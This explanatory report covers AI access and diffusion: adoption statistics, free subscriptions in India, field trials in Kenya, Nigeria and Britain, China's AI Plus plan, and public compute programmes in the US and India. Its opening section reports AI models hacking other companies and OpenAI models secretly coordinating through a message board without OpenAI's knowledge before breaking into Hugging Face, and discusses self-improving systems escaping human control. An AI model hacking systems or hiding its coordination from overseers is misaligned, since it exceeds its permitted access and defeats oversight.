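Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, objects to building superintelligence in the first place. Chan and Ortutay quote him asking why Meta thinks anyone could control something so much faster and more capable than people. He points to at least three incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, hacked other companies. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development and favour AI tools that people can control. Newton reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government for a framework for slowing AI development.

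Zuckerberg's essay suggests a partial reply. No single superintelligence would have to be trustworthy, because many of them, working for different people, would check one another. But this assumes that each one stays under its owner's control, which Aguirre doubts. If they cannot be controlled, they may still compete, but not on behalf of their owners.

The agents may not compete at all. A billion agents built on the same Meta model would share its flaws, so when one failed to recognise a danger, the others would probably fail too. AI systems have also recently cooperated in a way that their developer had not intended. Fortune reports that before OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, they had used an internal message board to help each other without OpenAI's knowledge. Those models came from one developer and had no rival owners to serve, so agents in a marketplace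 might behave differently.

Zuckerberg comes closest to Aguirre's worry when he discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable, then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. He believes that any developer that refuses to pursue this will fall behind. He also suggests that such a system might get a hundred times as much intelligence out of the same electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined. As a solution, he proposes that people direct the large majority of the world's compute towards their own goals.

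A majority of compute would not be enough by his own figure. Suppose the self-improving system has a share *s* of all compute and uses it 100 times as efficiently as everyone else. It has more effective compute than everyone else combined when 100 × *s* > 1 − *s*, or when *s* exceeds 1/101, just under 1%. People could therefore direct 99% of the world's compute and still have less effective compute than the system. They would keep their advantage only if the system's improvements spread quickly to everyone else's agents, or if several such systems restrained one another. Zuckerberg mentions the second possibility, but admits that he sees no clear way to count on the benevolence of a superintelligence that people do not direct.

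Zuckerberg has a better argument against the pause itself, which is that it would have to bind every country and company able to build frontier models. If only the United States paused, whoever continued elsewhere would take the lead. Aguirre can answer that governments have not yet seriously tried to agree on a pause. But a pause on new models would not settle who should be able to use the existing ones. Zuckerberg's case is easier to make for existing models, because researchers can measure what people gain from them.

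## What people gain from access: free subscriptions and field trials

In the second quarter of 2026, nearly one in five working-age people worldwide used generative AI, which produces text, code or images. Usage figures like this don't measure whether people benefited. Randomised trials give better evidence on that, because researchers choose at random who gets the AI tool. In trials so far, AI has reduced medical errors in Nairobi and improved students' English in Nigeria, while an AI adviser in Kenya helped strong businesses and hurt weak ones.

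### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, with separate averages for the Global North, roughly the rich countries, and the Global South. The table adds the second-quarter figures, reported in 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), and the ratio between the two groups' averages.

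| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the Global North and South as widening, and in percentage points it is. But use has grown by about a quarter in both since the first half of 2025, so the ratio between them has hardly changed.

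Part of the gap in AI use comes from unequal internet access. About 90% of people in the North use the internet, against 66% in the South. If the South had the same share of people online, and they used AI at the same rate as those already online there, its first-quarter rate would have been about 21% instead of 15.4%. That would close a little under half of the gap. This estimate is probably optimistic, since people who are still offline tend to be poorer and have less schooling.

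The countries that host the world's AI chips are not always the heaviest users of AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* ranked the United States 24th in adoption in late 2025, and the country had risen only to 21st by mid-2026, with 33.0%. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3% in the second quarter, while Thailand had 13.4%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymised data on its own platforms, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet use and population. People who own only a phone probably leave little trace in such data, so the adjustments matter most in poor countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that the measure leaves out AI built into other software, and that data are limited for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft has too little data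 to estimate use directly in much of Sub-Saharan Africa. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that these countries get their region's average, which is why several of them have identical values. A change in AI use in one of these countries could easily go unnoticed.

Anthropic counts conversations with its own model, Claude. Its figures therefore leave out people who use only rivals such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and all of China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. But they reflect how heavily people use AI, whereas Microsoft counts a person who asks one question the same as someone who works with AI all day. Anthropic found that in 2025 Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. Per working-age person, Singapore therefore used Claude 23 times as much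 as Nigeria.

In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that the top 20 countries' share of use, adjusted for population, rose from 45% to 48%. Within the United States, the top ten states' share fell from 40% to 38%.

Use is also uneven between kinds of work. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations in Claude's chat product in February 2026, though these occupations employ about 4% of American workers. In the June edition, Anthropic found that a typical work conversation in the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one in the worst-paid third. There are large exceptions. For example, tasks typical of pharmacists used about a twentieth as many tokens as tasks typical of statistical assistants, who earn far less.

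Official business surveys avoid the bias of data drawn from one supplier's customers. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before. The rate was 55% among large firms and 17% among small ones. It was above 60% in information and communication, far higher than in any other sector. In the United States, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey found a rate of around 18% at the start of 2026. The rate had been about 10% until late 2025, but much of the jump came from changing the question from whether firms used AI to produce goods or services to whether they used it in any business function.

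Both surveys count a firm where one person uses a chatbot the same as a firm that has reorganised itself around AI. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, and the American survey leaves out self-employed people without staff. Most businesses in poor countries are of these kinds.

### Free subscriptions in India

India is the largest test of what happens when price stops being an obstacle. In August 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go there, a cheap subscription with higher usage limits than the free version, at 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. From 4 November 2025, OpenAI gave a free year of ChatGPT Go to anyone in India who signed up during a promotional period.

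Google made its offer through Reliance Jio, India's largest mobile operator. Jio's customers could get 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan, which included its best Gemini model. Jio valued the offer at 35,100 rupees. At first customers had to be aged 18 to 25 and have an unlimited 5G plan, but Jio soon dropped the age limit. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, had already begun offering a free year of its Pro plan in July 2025 to the roughly 360 million customers of Airtel, Jio's main rival.

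At 399 rupees, ChatGPT Go already cost about 2% of the average Indian income, the most that the United Nations' affordability rule allows. Many Indians earn much less, so dropping the price still mattered. But Google's offer required a 5G phone and plan, which excluded many of the people least able to pay for AI. Women are especially likely to miss out, since women in South Asia are up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone, according to the United Nations Development Programme's article *The Next Great Divergence* (2026).

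In December 2025, Reuters reported estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 73 million daily users in India. That was about seven times as many as a year earlier and more than twice as many as in the United States. Gemini had an estimated 17 million, 15% more than before the Jio offer. Most of ChatGPT's growth probably came before its free-year offer, which had begun only weeks before the report. Everyone in India could claim that offer at the same time, so there is no comparison group to show how many people would have started using ChatGPT without it.

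The companies had commercial reasons for giving away subscriptions. India has hundreds of millions of young internet users who may later pay, and people who are used to one product and keep their work in it are less likely to switch. Conversations in Indian languages are also useful for improving models. Mobile operators could use the free subscriptions to sell more expensive data plans.

It is too early to know how many people will keep using these products without the subsidy. The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026, and the first Jio subscriptions run until the end of April 2027. Even then, renewals will be an imperfect measure of continued use. OpenAI asked users to register a payment method, so some people will pay for another month because they forgot to cancel. Others will return to the free version and keep using it regularly.

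India accounted for 5.8% of Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States. That is still only about a third of what its population would predict, since India has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, and Anthropic describes adoption within the country as concentrated. Lin (2025) argues in *Beyond Automation* that free trials like India's do little about unreliable broadband or the lack of modern devices. Lin calls the resulting gap between occasional questions and steady, productive use a "second-order digital divide".

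### A business adviser in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI advice makes small businesses more profitable. The researchers recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and gave a randomly chosen group an AI mentor on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The control group received a standard business guide. The researchers tracked revenue and profits over five months.

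On average, the mentor made no difference. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial did about 20% better with the mentor, and those that had been doing badly did about 10% worse. In a later version of the paper, these effects are roughly 15% and 8%.

Otis and colleagues at first thought that struggling entrepreneurs had asked about harder problems. Their later analysis found instead that struggling and stronger entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose different parts of it to follow. Weaker businesses tended to act on generic suggestions such as cutting prices or advertising more, which can reduce a thin margin, while stronger ones chose ideas that suited their situation.

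The entrepreneurs reported their own revenue and profits, and five months may be too short for some investments to pay off. Splitting a sample of 640 in two also makes each estimate less precise. Still, the trial is a serious problem for the idea that access to good advice is enough, because the gap between strong and weak businesses grew even though everyone in the treatment group had the same model at the same price.

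### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, built an assistant called AI Consult into its clinicians' patient-record software. At set points in a visit, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, automatically checked the notes and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant it had found no problem. Red meant the clinician had to look at the possible problem it had flagged before going on, though clinicians still made every decision.

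*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others did not. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The tool worked less well when Penda merely switched it on. In an early phase, clinicians left more than a third of visits with a red signal unresolved. After Penda appointed colleagues to coach them, measured how they responded and rewarded good use, that share fell to about a fifth among clinicians with AI Consult.

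Korom and colleagues found no case in which the assistant's advice caused harm. They also found no clear improvement in how patients felt afterwards. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Many illnesses in primary care get better with or without the right treatment, so detecting an effect on health would take a much larger study. OpenAI staff were among the paper's authors, which is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the study. The doctors judged written records, so some of the apparent gain could come from better notes rather than better care.

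### An after-school programme in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a six-week tutoring programme that the World Bank ran in mid-2024 for first-year senior secondary students in Benin City, Nigeria. Several hundred students from nine public schools took part, chosen by lottery from a larger group of volunteers. They met after school in computer rooms and worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. Teachers introduced each topic, suggested prompts and kept students on task.

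The students scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control group on a test covering English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English alone was 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Girls gained more than boys, and students who started with better marks gained more than the rest.

The World Bank equates the 0.3 to nearly two years of ordinary schooling, and by the same conversion the English result equals about a year and a half. These figures are large partly because students usually learn little in a year. The control group had no after-school programme, so the trial cannot separate the effect of AI from that of extra lessons with a teacher in the room. Separating them would require a third group with the same hours and teachers but no chatbot. The students had also volunteered, so others might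 gain less.

### Trials published in 2026

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied how people assess medical situations without a trained professional's help. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants could consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others could use any source they liked, usually a search engine.

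When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the control group. Many left out important details, and some ignored the model's correct suggestions. The participants were acting out a scenario and may have tried less hard than they would if they were ill. But the experiment shows that testing a model alone can badly overstate the benefit of access.

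*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a trial among firms that could already use AI. The researchers showed a random selection of 515 start-ups how other companies had reorganised their work around it. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Start-up revenues vary widely, so a few successful firms can pull up the average, and founders of fast-growing companies are far more skilled with technology than most business owners. Even so, information about how to use AI made a large difference among firms with equal access to it.

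The trials in Kenya and Nigeria used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Microsoft reports that GPT-4o scored 69% on the Japanese version of MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, and that GPT-5 scored 87% a year later. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models should make fewer medical mistakes and write better lessons, so the trials may understate what a clinic or school could gain today. It is less clear that newer models would help the weaker Kenyan businesses or the British participants, who had trouble choosing among suggestions and describing a problem. A model could ease these difficulties by asking good follow-up questions, but not by knowing more facts.

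### Why the results differ

The Kenyan mentor only responded to questions, and its users had to judge the answers alone. Penda's assistant checked work that clinicians were already doing, and a trained person decided what to do about each warning. This made it much less demanding to use. Penda's managers could also measure how it was used, so they noticed when clinicians were ignoring it and could respond.

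A trial in Turkey shows how much a tool's design can matter even when the underlying model is the same. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly 1,000 high-school students either an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutor version that, instead of answers, gave hints prepared with teachers, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised marks on practice problems by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away for an exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had AI, apparently because they had been copying its answers, which teachers were there to prevent in Benin City. The tutor version largely avoided this harm.

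Skill seems to grow with use. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a conversation success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The difference was 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and 4 after further controls for model, country and purpose. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and the data excluded people who had stopped using it. If practice explains part of the difference, countries and workers that start late will get less from the same model for some time.

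Language affects who can use a model. In South Korea, the share of people using AI rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025. Microsoft links this to GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. In Japan, use grew as the gap between models' English and Japanese scores on a common test shrank from 20 points to 9. Better language ability is a likely but unproven cause, because other things, including government policy, changed in both countries at the same time. Speakers of languages with little written material online may wait longer for the same improvement.

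Electricity is a more basic limit. Microsoft estimates that 98% of people in the Global North and 89% in the Global South have access to it, but a household can count as connected even if the power fails every evening. In Asia and the Pacific, about a quarter of people are offline, and UNDP reports that fewer than one in five rural residents there can do a simple calculation in a spreadsheet. UNDP compares handing out AI with the One Laptop per Child programme. Many schools in that programme received computers without trained teachers, suitable lessons or a reliable connection, and the computers often went unused.

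*Closing the Adoption Gap* (July 2026), a study by the American think tank New America, likewise examines what helps or hinders AI adoption in the Global South, beyond what the models can do. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds management and institutions to the list of obstacles. It recommends "small AI", meaning cheap, single-task tools adapted to local languages and needs. UNDP's examples are health or farming advice that works offline or on a basic phone.

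Small tools suit places where few people have a good connection, and narrow ones are easier to supervise. But a government that provides only these would leave its people without help for the many tasks no tool was designed for. The successful trials suggest a middle course. AI Consult and the Nigerian tutor both put a general frontier model inside a narrow routine, so the model could be replaced by a better one without retraining its users.

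### The economic case for spreading AI across all sectors

Economists call steam power, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General purpose technologies 'Engines of growth'?*, defined these technologies by three conditions: many sectors can use them, they keep improving, and they prompt users to invent things that make them more valuable. UNDP and many others include AI in this category.

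The case for spreading such a technology widely begins with arithmetic. Even a huge improvement in one industry adds little to the whole economy if that industry is small. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated AI's effect on American productivity over ten years in a way that comes down to three factors:

productivity gain = share of work that AI could do × share of that work where using AI pays × saving in cost

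Acemoglu put these at 19.9%, 23% and 14.4%, which gives a gain of only 0.66%. If using AI were profitable in all the work it could do, the gain would be about 2.9%, more than four times as large, without any improvement in the technology. He took his inputs from studies of early models, and today's models can do far more of the work, so the total is out of date. But because the factors multiply, an economy loses more by using AI in only a few places as AI becomes more capable.

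History suggests the gains also take time. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) describes how American factories at first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and saved little. Large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Kim and colleagues found something similar on a small scale among start-ups.

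Bresnahan and Trajtenberg add a reason why markets may spread a technology too slowly. When a hospital works out how to use AI well, other hospitals can copy it, and AI developers have more reason to build better medical tools. The hospital pays the whole cost of experimenting but gets only part of the benefit, so it experiments too little. Governments can correct this by sharing the cost, running trials or publishing what works. Such help may matter most in the sectors Lin calls "AI-poor", such as schools, care work, public administration and retail. These sectors often have tight budgets and old computer systems, so they may be the last to adopt AI even where it would be useful.

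The argument assumes that adoption saves money or improves results. For the struggling Kenyan businesses, the last factor in the formula was negative, so giving the same tool to more businesses like them would have lowered the total. A government that wants to benefit from wider adoption therefore has to care about how people use AI as well as how many use it.

### China's AI Plus plan

China has gone furthest in making the spread of AI a national goal. In August 2025, its State Council, or cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus" to bring AI into six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The council wants new smart devices, AI agents and other applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and AI to be part of the whole economy and society by 2035. It told ministries and local governments to open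 up data, support pilot projects and help companies apply AI, and it encouraged open-source models.

The plan does not define the penetration rate precisely, so officials will have much freedom to decide whether they have met the target. If they count smartphones and cars with AI features, the rate could pass 70% without much change in how people work. Local officials who need to report progress also have a reason to favour what is easy to count.

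Use of generative AI in China has grown fast. CNNIC, the official internet research centre, counted 515 million users in June 2025 and 602 million, about 43% of the population, in December. The head of the National Data Administration said the country was processing 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, up from 30 trillion in mid-2025. Cheap domestic models and competition between large internet companies were driving growth before the plan existed, so the plan can explain only part of the increase. Token counts measure activity, and a badly designed agent that repeats its work uses more tokens than a good one.

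CNNIC's figure also casts doubt on the size of the gap between North and South. Microsoft put AI use in China at about 16% of working-age people in late 2025. CNNIC surveys people directly and may count AI features inside other apps, which Microsoft leaves out. China has more than a fifth of the Global South's working-age population, so if its true rate were 40%, the South's average would be about five points higher. That would remove over a third of the 12.6-point gap, though use in the rest of the South would be unchanged.

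Better evidence on AI Plus would come from comparing productivity, service quality and wages in places that adopted AI early with those in similar places that adopted it later. China often tries policies in selected cities first, which could make this comparison possible if the government publishes the results.

### Jobs and dependence

Critics of rapid spread reply that the savings in Acemoglu's formula are often wages that workers no longer receive. UNDP reports that about 4.7% of women's jobs in a recent sample were highly exposed to automation by AI, compared with 2.4% of men's. It also reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 5%. Lin cites a review in which firms that adopted AI hired about 13% fewer people for junior roles. Companies that stop hiring beginners may save money now but run short of experienced staff later, while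 young people lose the chance to learn.

Software, the field where AI has spread furthest, is a partial counterexample. Microsoft reports that the number of American software developers grew by 8.5% in 2025, to a record of about 2.2 million, and that employment in March 2026 was about 4% higher than a year earlier. It attributes the growth to people wanting more software as it gets cheaper. AI can add jobs in this way only where demand grows faster than productivity. A payroll department that works twice as fast still has the same number of payslips to prepare. Microsoft also has an interest in this explanation because it sells AI coding tools, and total employment can rise while openings for beginners fall.

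How serious displacement becomes depends largely on how capable AI gets. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy in 2030. In scenarios where growth is at most about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range, and wages hold steady or rise. In scenarios where the economy grows faster than it ever has, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer, although society as a whole is much richer.

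Displacement could also fall unevenly between countries. A country whose people process documents or answer calls for foreign companies can lose that work even if few of its own firms use AI. Refusing to adopt AI at home would not protect those jobs, because the foreign companies decide whether to automate them, and it might deprive local firms of the tools they need to find other work.

Dependence is a separate problem that grows as AI becomes part of daily work. A clinic that has built a supplier's model into its records cannot easily do without it if the price doubles or the supplier withdraws the service. Its staff may also become less able to catch errors unaided. India's free subscriptions create a milder version of this problem, because a person who has spent a free year organising coursework or a small business around one product must then pay or start again with another.

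Penda's design offers some protection, because a clinic that owns its software can switch the model behind it. Competition also helps, and Indian users had it when three companies were offering free plans at once. UNDP proposes that countries too small to bargain alone pool money for shared computing centres, data and models in local languages. One example is a Southeast Asian cloud for AI research. This would give these countries an alternative to a foreign supplier, but they would have to pay for the chips and persuade people to use what they built.

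## Public computing in the United States and India

The United States and India both use public money to supply compute to people who cannot buy it. American researchers can apply for free time on machines that federal agencies and companies provide. India pays part of the cost when start-ups, universities and others rent chips from private data centres. The American programme responds to universities' shrinking role in AI research, while India's is mainly meant to help Indian teams build their own models.

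### How universities lost ground

In 2012, a team from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest to recognise objects in photographs, using a neural network trained on GPUs. Few people had expected this method, called deep learning, to work so well, and AI research soon moved from ordinary processors to specialised chips.

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used this surprise to measure who gained. They collected 171,394 papers published at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, and deep learning had hardly affected the other 47. For each AI conference, they built what economists call a synthetic control, combining data from the other 47 to estimate who would have published there if deep learning had not taken off.

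Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

The method captures the effects of everything that came with deep learning, including the advantage of large private datasets and the money to hire professors. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the split only partly to compute, because the firms' papers dealt more with deep learning than the universities' papers. Their evidence therefore shows who gained more clearly than it shows why they gained.

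In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) counted models instead of papers. From a database of about 650 notable models, they selected those in the top quarter for training compute among models of their time. They left out models notable only for wide use, since that criterion tends to favour company products. Academic labs made about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Besiroglu and colleagues also examined the hardware reported in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, and found that teams with industry members used hardware five times as powerful as other teams did.

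Universities have since almost disappeared from such counts. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry alone, five to industry-academia collaborations, and one to academia alone.

### What academics can do with a few chips

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what hardware they could use. They typically had one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so it may not represent academics in general. But Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, likewise found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper. Published numbers can be too low, since 46% of the 140 papers whose authors answered a survey by Hao's team reported fewer GPUs than the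 work had used.

A few chips can do more than many academics assume. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 A100 GPUs three days to train. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100s could repeat the training in 18 days with better software settings. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, but a small model is often enough to test an idea about training.

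Compute also explains little about which papers become influential. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 with usable hardware details, the fifth with the most powerful hardware had over 80% of the total computing capacity but only 27 to 32% of the citations. Ten times the capacity was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking.

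This weakens the claim that researchers need huge machines to do good work. However, the study includes only work that researchers completed and published. If a university abandons an experiment because it needs 500 chips, that experiment doesn't appear in the data. Much academic work also starts from models that companies trained and released, so a paper that needed only four GPUs may depend on a model that a company trained on thousands.

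### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American attempt to give researchers more compute. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. More than 25 private partners have contributed, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot has separate routes for research, teaching, start-up projects (a researcher's first, small projects) and partnerships with particular companies, according to slides from a 2026 event at the Information Sciences Institute in California. A full research request takes a three-page proposal, while a start-up request needs only a short description, is capped and gets an answer within two weeks, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). Only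 researchers and educators based in the United States can apply. Reviewers assess full requests every month, and successful projects get resources for a year. If a machine has too little free time, NAIRR moves the project to another. Users must also make their results open, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*.

The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, as Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. One donor, Voltage Park, which rents out AI chips, contributed a million hours of H100 time. Shared equally, that would give each team or educator four H100s for about 12 days. xAI's Colossus has 200,000 chips, so it runs a million chip-hours in five hours.

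A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot has cost much less. In 2025, UIDP, an association of universities and companies, put NSF's investment at $30 million and companies' in-kind contributions at $80 million a year. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $80 million would rent about 3,700 H100s for a year. The companies also gave access to models and software, so they probably donated less computing time than that.

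The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF is making NAIRR permanent. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will build a single national portal, train users and coordinate the suppliers. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award cannot pay for research or new machines. An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the money comes from the agency's normal budget.

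NAIRR now has a permanent organisation, but it still depends on other federal programmes and company donations for chips. One possible source is the $100 million programme for state and regional AI computing hubs that NSF announced in August 2026.

### Whether free compute reaches those without it

Earlier national programmes shared scientific supercomputers in a similar way. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time from 2014 to 2023. Allen and Taufer count 146 such universities in their analysis of research spending. The current programme, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions.

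Research universities employ more researchers, so they would get more than an equal share even under a fair system. Based on the two percentages, the average user at a research-intensive university got only about a fifth more computing time than the average user elsewhere. This suggests that most of the gap comes from who becomes a user, and that larger allocations for existing users would do little to close it.

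One obstacle is the application. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises applicants to estimate the GPU-hours they need and list the types of GPU their code has already run on, which is hard for someone who has never had a GPU. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, argue that complex applications favour institutions that are already well equipped. American educators quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) describe departments that rely on one technical employee, or on a professor who helps without pay, because industry hires skilled staff away.

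NAIRR's small start-up requests and the training that the operations centre will offer should help with this. NSF points out that the pilot has reached all 50 states, but this is weak evidence of wide access because a single project at a state's largest university is enough for that state to count. A better test would be how many users come from teaching colleges and smaller universities, and how many of those users had no access to GPUs before.

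### The IndiaAI Mission

Bianchini and colleagues found that inequality between countries in AI publications has risen sharply over the past decade, while in most other fields it has stayed stable or fallen slightly. India has many AI researchers and engineers but few of the chips they need. The free chatbot subscriptions that companies offered Indians in 2025 let people use foreign models but not train new ones.

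The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years, 44% of it for compute. The government invites private data centres to bid to supply chips, rather than buying its own. The lowest bid for each type of chip sets the price, and other suppliers can join by matching it. Users book time on the chips through a government portal.

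The mission at first aimed for 10,000 chips. By the end of 2025, suppliers had committed about 38,000, and in February 2026 the government announced plans for another 20,000. If each chip is counted as one H100, the 38,000 are about 0.2% of the world's AI compute. The average price after subsidy was 65 rupees an hour, or about 73 US cents.

Start-ups, small firms, universities, students and public bodies can apply, and those that qualify get up to 40% off the price. The largest allocations have gone to twelve teams that the government chose to build Indian foundation models, which are general models that others can adapt. Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, received a subsidy of about 990 million rupees ($11 million) and the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. That is nearly 18 million chip-hours, or 18 times what Voltage Park gave to all of NAIRR. India has concentrated its support on a few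 developers, while the American pilot spread smaller amounts over hundreds of projects.

Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026 and later released the weights of both. BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented a 17-billion-parameter model covering 22 Indian languages. None of these is a frontier model. They are most likely to be useful where foreign models are weakest, such as in speech and in languages with little text online. Besiroglu and colleagues say public compute should support models for such languages, because companies have little financial reason to make them. It is hard to tell how much the subsidy changed, since Sarvam had already raised about $41 million from investors and might have trained a smaller model without public help.

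### What a million rupees buys

In January 2025, India's technology minister gave the price of the mission's high-end chips as 150 rupees an hour before subsidy. A 40% discount brings that to 90 rupees. He put commercial prices abroad at $2.50 to $3 an hour, or at least about 220 rupees. An Indian university with a million rupees (about $11,300) to spend on training could therefore buy about 11,100 chip-hours at the discounted price, compared with about 4,500 at the lower commercial price.

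The number of chip-hours a program can buy is its budget divided by the hourly price. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that, on H100s, Pythia-1B takes about 768 chip-hours to train and a version with 6.9 billion parameters takes about 6,144.

| Price per H100-hour | Chip-hours for 1 million rupees | Complete runs, 1-billion model | Complete runs, 6.9-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 rupees (Indian rate after subsidy) | 11,111 | 14 | 1 |
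| 220 rupees (commercial rate) | 4,545 | 5 | 0 |

At the Indian rate, the university can train the larger model and have almost 5,000 hours left for experiments, while at the commercial rate it runs out of money about three-quarters of the way through training.

The subsidy accounts for 60 of the 130 rupees saved per hour, and the low price that suppliers agreed to accounts for the other 70. The saving from the low price is less secure, because a supplier that can charge other customers 220 rupees has little reason to offer more chips at 150. The university also needs several chips at once, and a low price doesn't help if all the chips are in use.

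The mission's average price of 65 rupees would make the difference look even larger, but that average includes weaker chips. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that an H100 trains these models about twice as fast as an A100, so an A100 is cheaper for this work only if it costs less than half as much per hour.

### Checking what companies claim

Supporters of public compute also argue that it makes AI safer, because outsiders can study how models fail. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot and record its mistakes, but researchers who have a model's weights and enough chips can also study its internal calculations, or train it further to see what makes a fault better or worse. They can find out which part of training caused a problem by training small models that differ in only one respect.

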